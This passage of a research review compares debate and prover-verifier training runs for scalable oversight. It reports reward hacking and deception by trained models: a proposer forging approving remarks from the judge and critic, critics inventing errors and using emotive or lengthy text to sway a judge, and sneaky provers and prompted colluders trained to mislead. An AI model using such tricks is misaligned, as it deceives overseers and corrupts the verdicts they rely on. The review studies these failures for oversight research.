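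Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not an artefact of scale, because gradient-based training cannot learn the incentives that the theory describes. Their abstract also says that agents converge to strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses. That claim is hard to reconcile with the flat KL divergence, because a prover that had learned to exploit the estimator would have moved away from its starting policy. Guan and Hou also say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

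The schedule may explain part of it. The run lasted up to 100 iterations and updated the prover every fifth iteration, so the prover got at most 20 updates. Under the theory, the estimator should get several updates for each prover update so that it is always close to its best response to the prover, but this assumes that training continues until both converge.

The signal may also have been too weak to learn from. In the original protocol, an honest prover can secure an expected reward of $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$. With $\rho=4$ and $d=2$, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. Wrong labels could easily obscure a reward this small, and Guan and Hou report that their labels were noisy.

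Their own list of limitations, which includes small models, shallow debates and no direct training in how to break up a claim, is consistent with this. Model size is unlikely to be the only cause, because the prover's reward also stayed near zero in versions with three and eight billion parameters. But the eight-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations, which allows only about 24 prover updates if it followed the same schedule. Because learning never started with this training setup, the experiment does not show where prover–estimator debate would end up if learning did start. It also does not show whether the change in rewards mattered, since no run used the original zero-sum rewards for comparison.

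Guan and Hou suggest rebuilding the experiment in stages. They would begin with claims a program can check, train the estimator until it is calibrated, and only then let the prover learn against it. Adding a run with the original rewards at the last stage would separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of the task's difficulty.

### Retraining a verifier between rounds

Training the judge and the provers in alternation has worked better. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. One network plays both a helpful prover, which should write correct solutions, and a sneaky prover, which should write wrong ones. Both try to convince a much smaller verifier. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell right from wrong solutions, using a mixture of solutions from earlier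 rounds' provers. It then stays frozen while the provers train against it with PPO and a small KL penalty. Both models return to their starting weights before the next round, so only the verifier's training data carries over.

The verifier scores one solution at a time. A solution with an above-average score earns that score if it suits the prover's role and loses the same amount if it does not. Any other solution gets a reward of −1. The average covers only solutions to the same problem by the same prover, so the sneaky prover's solutions cannot change the helpful prover's reward during a round. The payoffs are separable, and so are the KL penalties. The provers compete only across rounds, when training on the sneaky prover's solutions makes the next verifier harder to fool.

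Shared weights also link the helpful and sneaky provers. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that training the same network to be wrong caused this. Sharing weights might also have held the sneaky prover back, making the verifier look more robust than it was. To test this, they trained separate sneaky provers against the verifiers from each round. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pre-training compute, no attack on verifiers from after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, some attacks succeeded until round 4.

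A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable. One with as much compute as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, possibly because a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself.

The verifier was the only judge used in training, but people benefited too. Contractors given 45 seconds per problem judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds, although the sneaky prover's errors became harder for them to find.

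The experiment also shows how a learned judge can come to rely on the wrong cues. Under an alternative reward, which gave a fixed penalty to any solution that did not suit the prover's role, the two provers soon developed different styles. Throughout training, a very small model could tell which prover had written a solution. The verifier could then sort solutions by style and learn little about mathematics, much as Anthropic's judge could have relied on the stock opening. Under the main reward, the styles became hard to tell apart in later rounds.

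Kim and Lee, in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, repeated the method with much smaller models and found a large loss of accuracy. Their prover solved 22.3 per cent of test problems, compared with 57.0 per cent for a model trained only to be correct. In their own version, a "translator" only rewrites the solutions of the model trained to be correct, and accuracy stayed at 56.9 per cent over eight rounds of training. The translator loses reward if it makes a wrong original answer convincing, so its reward matches the verifier's more closely. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, so the KL penalty was probably tiny compared with the penalty of 2 for a solution that failed its role. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the results easier to check.

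### Debate with a verifier that learns from its own verdicts

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) compared several protocols, including a debate between two provers. The task was to decide whether a short program met its specification, when a model might have inserted a subtle bug. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o mini the verifier. Both learned over eight rounds of expert iteration, imitating successful examples of their own earlier behaviour.

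Every protocol improved modestly on a verifier trained alone. The largest gains, about 11 per cent, came when the verifier questioned one prover, or two provers on the same side, over several messages. Debate gained less, partly because of how the verifier was trained. It started out reluctant to accept programs, and its training data included only the cases it had judged correctly. If half the programs are correct, and the verifier accepts 20 per cent of the correct ones and rejects 90 per cent of the faulty ones, acceptances make up only 18 per cent of the examples it learns from, so it keeps rejecting too many correct programs.

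Hammond and Adam-Day corrected this by replacing some of the verifier's verdicts with the true answer, doing so less often as training went on. The share of programs that the verifier always got wrong then fell under every protocol, and debate did particularly well on this measure. But the verifier trained alone also became much more accurate, while average accuracy under the protocols changed little, so part of the protocols' original lead over this baseline had come from its poor training. The original failure did not depend on whether the provers' payoffs summed to a constant, and readers could easily have mistaken it for a weakness of debate.

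### A judge with no correct answers to learn from

In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a Gemma 4 model writes moral arguments and judges them with the same weights, so the judge changes at every training step. Unlike the judges above, which all learned from known answers, it never receives a correct answer. For each prompt, the model writes eight arguments and compares all 28 pairs in both orders. If its preference changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie.

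If a win is worth 1 point and a tie ½, the eight arguments always share 28 points, so the rewards are constant-sum. The paper nevertheless finds that this training makes models decisive but pliable. Each update changes how the model argues and which arguments it prefers. The total would still be 28 if the model came to prefer worse arguments.

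## Published runs with a frozen judge

Freezing the judge keeps the debaters' game fixed, but it also leaves the judge's flaws uncorrected, so a debater that finds one can keep exploiting it.

### Search against an image classifier

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate without language, using MNIST digits and a small neural network as the judge. The judge first learned to recognise digits from four or six nonzero pixels picked at random, and its weights then stayed fixed. In each debate, one debater defended the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing a pixel. The judge saw only those pixels, and the debater whose digit it rated higher won. Before each move, a program tried 10,000 continuations against the judge and picked the most promising move, and the debaters did not learn.

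With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit for 59.4 per cent of images. When debaters chose the six pixels and the liar had to name its digit at the start, the honest side beat all nine possible lies on 88.9 per cent of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent. When the liar could instead win with any false digit the judge favoured, the honest side won 74.4 per cent of debates with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four.

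In six-pixel debates where the liar did not commit to a digit, the honest debater won 81.5 per cent of the time when it moved second and 67.4 per cent when it moved first. The second debater could copy any winning strategy the first had by ignoring the first move.

Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. For example, a liar could easily persuade the judge that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues think this was because the debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels. A black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke would have exposed the lie, but the rules did not let the honest debater reveal one.

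They kept the judge fixed on purpose, because training it together with the debaters would have used the true answers during the game.

### A judge fine-tuned in advance

Arnesen and colleagues trained language models to debate hard questions from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset that Anthropic had used. Each debater defends one of two answers, and the judge sees only the parts of the story that the debaters quote. The debaters write their opening speeches at the same time, read each other's, and then write second speeches, again at the same time.

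The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned before the run on human judges' verdicts, about a tenth of which were wrong. Without fine-tuning, the model gave overconfident probabilities and agreed with a lone consultant 72 per cent of the time, although the consultant's assigned answer was right only half the time.

The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model that had first been trained to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. In each self-play debate, one side writes two versions of its opening and then two versions of its second speech for each opening, so the judge scores four endings. A speech's score $C(a)$ is the judge's average confidence in that side over the endings that follow it.

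The training method was a modified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses instead of rewarding one response at a time. Standard DPO records only which response is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. For two speeches $a$ and $a'$ on the same side, the network should prefer $a$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\gamma\,[C(a)-C(a')]\big),$$

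where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly differences in confidence count. The preference implied by the network's own probabilities is

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{x(a)}{x_0(a)}-\log\frac{x(a')}{x_0(a')}\right]\right).$$

If training made the two equal for every pair, the policy would be

$$x(a)\;\propto\;x_0(a)\,\exp\!\big(\gamma\,C(a)/\beta\big).$$

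This is the best response under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta/\gamma$. The run used $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=7$, so the effective coefficient was about 0.07. If two speeches are equally likely under the reference model and one earns 0.2 more confidence, the trained policy should prefer it by about 16 to 1. A coefficient of 0.5 would give odds of only 1.5 to 1. (The calculation leaves out a small extra term that encourages the model to imitate the better speech.)

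The second speeches answer the first ones, so the KL penalties are not separable. But the score for an opening speech includes only the judge's confidence, not the later penalties, so a debater gains nothing merely by getting its opponent to write unusual text.

#### Three ways to score confidence

Arnesen and colleagues compared rewards based on confidence, log-odds and log-confidence by running one round of training with each. They adjusted $\gamma$ so that the preferred speeches had the same total weight in all three.

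| Reward | Win rate against the model before DPO | Win rate against standard DPO | Win rate against the confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 76% | 71% | 42% |
| Log-confidence | 79% | 67% | 41% |

They chose plain confidence because it won most often. The comparison doesn't test which reward leads to the most accurate verdicts. It also tests little of the problem with log-confidence, which is that the debaters' total reward varies with the verdict and can make both prefer an undecided judge. The method averages confidence over the sampled endings before taking the logarithm, so an argument that raises average confidence from 50 to 58 per cent scores higher under all three rewards, however risky it is. Debaters could still become somewhat risk-averse, because each average covers only one or two endings.

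Within a pair, the formulas differ only in how strongly they favour the better speech. With plain confidence, a rise from 10 to 20 per cent counts as much as a rise from 80 to 90. With log-confidence, the rise from 10 to 20 counts as much as a rise from 40 to 80, so training puts more weight on speeches by debaters who are losing badly.

#### More accurate verdicts, little use of rebuttal

The fully trained debater won 67 per cent of debates against other checkpoints, compared with 31 per cent for the model before DPO. On a test set of 433 questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when the trained debater debated a copy of itself than when the model before DPO did. The judge had never trained on these debaters' speeches. Consultants trained the same way became more persuasive without making the judge more accurate.

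The trained debaters also quoted about twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants quoted less. The debaters' win rates under a different, untrained judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under the original judge, compared with only 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants had probably learned habits that appealed to one particular judge, and having an opponent seems to have discouraged this in the debaters.

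Rebuttal added little to the judge's accuracy. Averaged over checkpoints, the judge was right 77 per cent of the time after a debate and 75 per cent after reading speeches from two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. The judge was as accurate after debates with one speech per side as after debates with two.

This makes the run an easy case for self-play. If the most persuasive speech for one side hardly depends on what the other side says, each debater can improve almost as if its opponent were fixed. The result is good evidence that training debaters can help a frozen judge, but it provides little evidence about whether self-play converges when debaters have to answer each other.

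### Better solutions and worse verdicts

Debaters depended on each other more in a 2026 run that Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. The run used MATH, a dataset of competition problems. One Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters played both proposer and critic for zero-sum rewards, and the main judge was a weaker Llama model with 8 billion. In the short version, the critic replied once to the proposed solution. The long version added a rebuttal from the proposer and a final reply from the critic.

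The experimenters ran eight debates on each question at every training step. They used each role's average reward over the eight as its baseline, much as in SPIRAL. This seemed to help in small trials.

The proposer's solutions to held-out problems became more accurate during training. With the weak judge, both debate versions did better than a proposer trained on the judge's verdict without a critic, but worse than one trained on true answers. With the Qwen model itself as judge, the methods gave similar results because that judge already recognised correct solutions almost perfectly.

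Meanwhile, the weak judge's verdicts got worse. In the long version, they were correct much less often after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. It would even call a solution correct in its first critique and then denounce it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

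These two trends are compatible because the proposer learns from the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions. Suppose the judge accepts 80 per cent of correct solutions and 50 per cent of wrong ones, and a harsh critic lowers these rates to 40 and 10 per cent. If 70 per cent of solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 71 to 55 per cent. But a correct solution still earns 0.3 more than a wrong one on average, and subtracting the mean reward removes the overall drop in reward.

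The rise in accuracy is weak evidence that debate caused it. The experimenters plotted a single random seed and had put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the version without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the model could already solve most of the problems at the start, and they think this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model learning to work within that limit.

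The experimenters blame the rules for the critic's behaviour, since the critic always gains from a rejection and speaks last. They suggest simultaneous final statements, which would keep the rewards zero-sum. They also suggest a large penalty for critiques the proposer can show to be spurious. That would make the game general-sum unless the proposer received the amount the critic lost, and someone would still have to decide which critiques were spurious.

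### Google DeepMind's run

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and more capable models. The debater was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge solved 66.7 per cent of the held-out problems on its own. The debater started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

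The proposer, Alice, writes a solution, and the critic, Bob, writes a critique of it. Both can reason at length in a section that neither the judge nor the opponent sees. Critiques were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and solutions had no limit. Alice earns her share of the judge's votes, $r$, and Bob earns his, $1-r$, subject to the length and format penalties. The shared network therefore plays a constant-sum game, except for the penalties.

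For each problem in a training batch, the program picks one turn at random and samples several alternative responses for it. It continues the debate from each response to a verdict, but only the responses at the chosen turn update the network. About half of each batch trains Alice and the other half trains Bob. The paper describes the reinforcement learning algorithm as proprietary and does not report a KL penalty.

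#### What happened without a critic

As a baseline, Kenton and colleagues trained Alice alone on the same judge's verdicts. Her reward kept rising, but her accuracy soon peaked and then fell. She had learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who was not taking part. These impersonations appeared in about 90 per cent of her solutions 30 per cent of the way through training, and in almost all by 60 per cent. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as its checking became more superficial.

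In one example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The task was to count the possible typing orders after lunch, given that letter 8 was typed before lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 would always be the first one typed after lunch, and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 may already have been typed, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the remaining letters. Alice's solution included made-up remarks in which Bob found no flaws and the judge approved, and the real judge accepted it.

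Such tricks transfer easily between problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, judge hacking began sooner. They suggest that a judge's errors are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each one.

#### Accuracy with a critic

| Training signal | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
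| Judge, after a debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on true answers. The gain was only 2 percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues warn that they counted several answers to the same question as independent evidence, so their statistics overstate how certain it is.

Accuracy after the peak matters more, because a developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and would probably train the baseline for too long. With debate, accuracy stayed close to its peak, and the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer than with the baseline.

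Debate training used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and spent only half of each batch on Alice, so slower learning could have delayed the judge hacking. Another experiment suggests that slower learning is not the whole explanation. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts then held up best when Alice could rebut Bob's critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no critic. With the rebuttal, Alice was nearly as accurate as she was with the stronger judge and a single critique. A single-player run at the lower learning rate would test more directly whether slower learning delayed the hacking.

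#### Whether the debaters had stopped improving

A steady win rate does not show that learning has stopped, because both debaters may be improving at the same pace or cycling. In a cycle, each new version of a debater would keep beating its opponent's recent versions, while current versions stayed evenly matched. Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by pairing each version of Alice with versions of Bob from 5 per cent of the training run earlier and later, and doing the same for Bob.

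Alice improved against a fixed Bob for about the first 40 per cent of the run, and Bob improved against a fixed Alice for about the first 25 per cent. After that, neither improved consistently, and the win rates showed no clear cycle. This fits with Alice's accuracy, which levelled off at about the same time. A very slow cycle could still go unnoticed, because versions so close together might differ too little to reveal it.

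#### The critic without a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues say in their blog post that Alice's accuracy collapsed during these runs.

This failure arose in a nearly constant-sum game. The main reward terms other than $r$ and $1-r$ were the format penalties, since there was no word limit to enforce. The debaters had no bonus to share and no reward for going easy on each other. Bob found a way to win that had little to do with whether Alice was right. The fix, a penalty on Bob's extra words, moved the rewards further from a constant sum.

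The collapse probably happened because Alice could no longer learn much from the verdicts. If each of the judge's eight votes had a 2 per cent chance of favouring a correct solution and a 1 per cent chance of favouring a wrong one, Alice would get no votes for 85 per cent of her correct solutions and 92 per cent of her wrong ones. Most correct solutions would then earn the same reward as most wrong ones. In the MATH run, the critic also misled the judge, but correct solutions must still have earned noticeably more than wrong ones.

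Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes, whereas Alice has to prepare for any critique he might choose. Even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and told the judge that it had to reject a catastrophic error, although the judge had instructions to ignore persuasive language.

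The restriction may leave Bob too few words to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues are less concerned about whether he is honest. They keep only Alice's first solution after training and compare Bob to a defence lawyer, who should argue as strongly as possible whatever the facts. But they say his tricks do not inspire confidence, because the tricks may stop the judge from noticing real flaws.

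#### Debaters told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also prompted Alice to hide a mistake in her solution and give a wrong final answer. In some runs with the weakened judge, they told Bob to collude with her against it by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones.

Training overrode Alice's instruction. She went back to solving the problems properly, and her peak accuracy was about the same as without the misleading prompts. Bob kept inventing errors, which made the judge's verdicts worse. Alice probably recovered because a correct solution was easier to defend than a false one. As Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, a prompt is a mild test, because a model that had learned deception as a goal might resist training more.

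#### Other ways to use the same judge

One alternative that Kenton and colleagues tried was also constant-sum. The judge compared two of Alice's solutions to the same problem and gave 1 to the better one and 0 to the other. Neither solution included a response to the other, and nobody pointed out errors. The model learned to hack the judge faster than it did in the single-player baseline. Competition for a fixed reward was therefore not enough, and the critique seems to be what helped.

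Preliminary debates with draws or a frozen critic also failed to beat the baseline. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-$N$ selection experiment, however, an unoptimised critic captured most of the benefit. Both findings could be right, because a proposer in a long training run can learn tricks that defeat a fixed critic on every question, while selecting among samples does not train the proposer.

### The runs compared

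Work published since August 2026 has not changed this situation much. In October, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still described preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge. It tested panels of judges as one possible remedy. With a panel, a debater would gain less from exploiting one judge's quirks.

*Beyond Risk Cues* (November 2026) applies debate to detecting scam videos. It fine-tunes a network shared by the debaters on selected high-scoring examples, which is closer to imitation than to a game with payoffs. It also trains its judge on debates. As a useful precaution, it splits the training videos into two halves and uses a debater trained on one half to produce the judge's training debates for the other, so the judge trains on arguments about videos the debaters have not trained on.

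The table covers the main runs that trained models with rewards from a judge or verifier, and the original image experiment. It leaves out Hammond and Adam-Day's work because their models imitated successful examples. It also leaves out Kim and Lee's variation on Kirchner and colleagues' method, and the model that ranked its own moral arguments.

| Run | Judge updated during training | Verdict rewards constant-sum | Other rewards | KL penalty | Weights shared | Turn order |
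|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | No | Yes | None | None; the debaters search | No debater weights | Alternating pixels |
| *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | Yes, alongside the debaters | Yes | Preference-model score | Not reported | Yes | One simultaneous statement each |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | No; fine-tuned beforehand | Yes | None | Yes, within DPO; β = 0.5 | Yes | Two simultaneous speeches each |
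| Kirchner and colleagues, 2024 | Yes, between rounds | No, but separable within a round | Depends on whether the solution suits the prover's role | Yes, small | Yes | No exchange; each solution scored alone |
| MATH run, 2026 | No | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | Proposer first, critic last |
| Guan and Hou, 2026 | Final judges no; estimator yes | No | Correct final answers, for the prover | Yes, for the prover | No | Prover and estimator alternate |
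| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | No | Yes | Length and format penalties | Not reported | Yes | Proposer, critic, sometimes a rebuttal |
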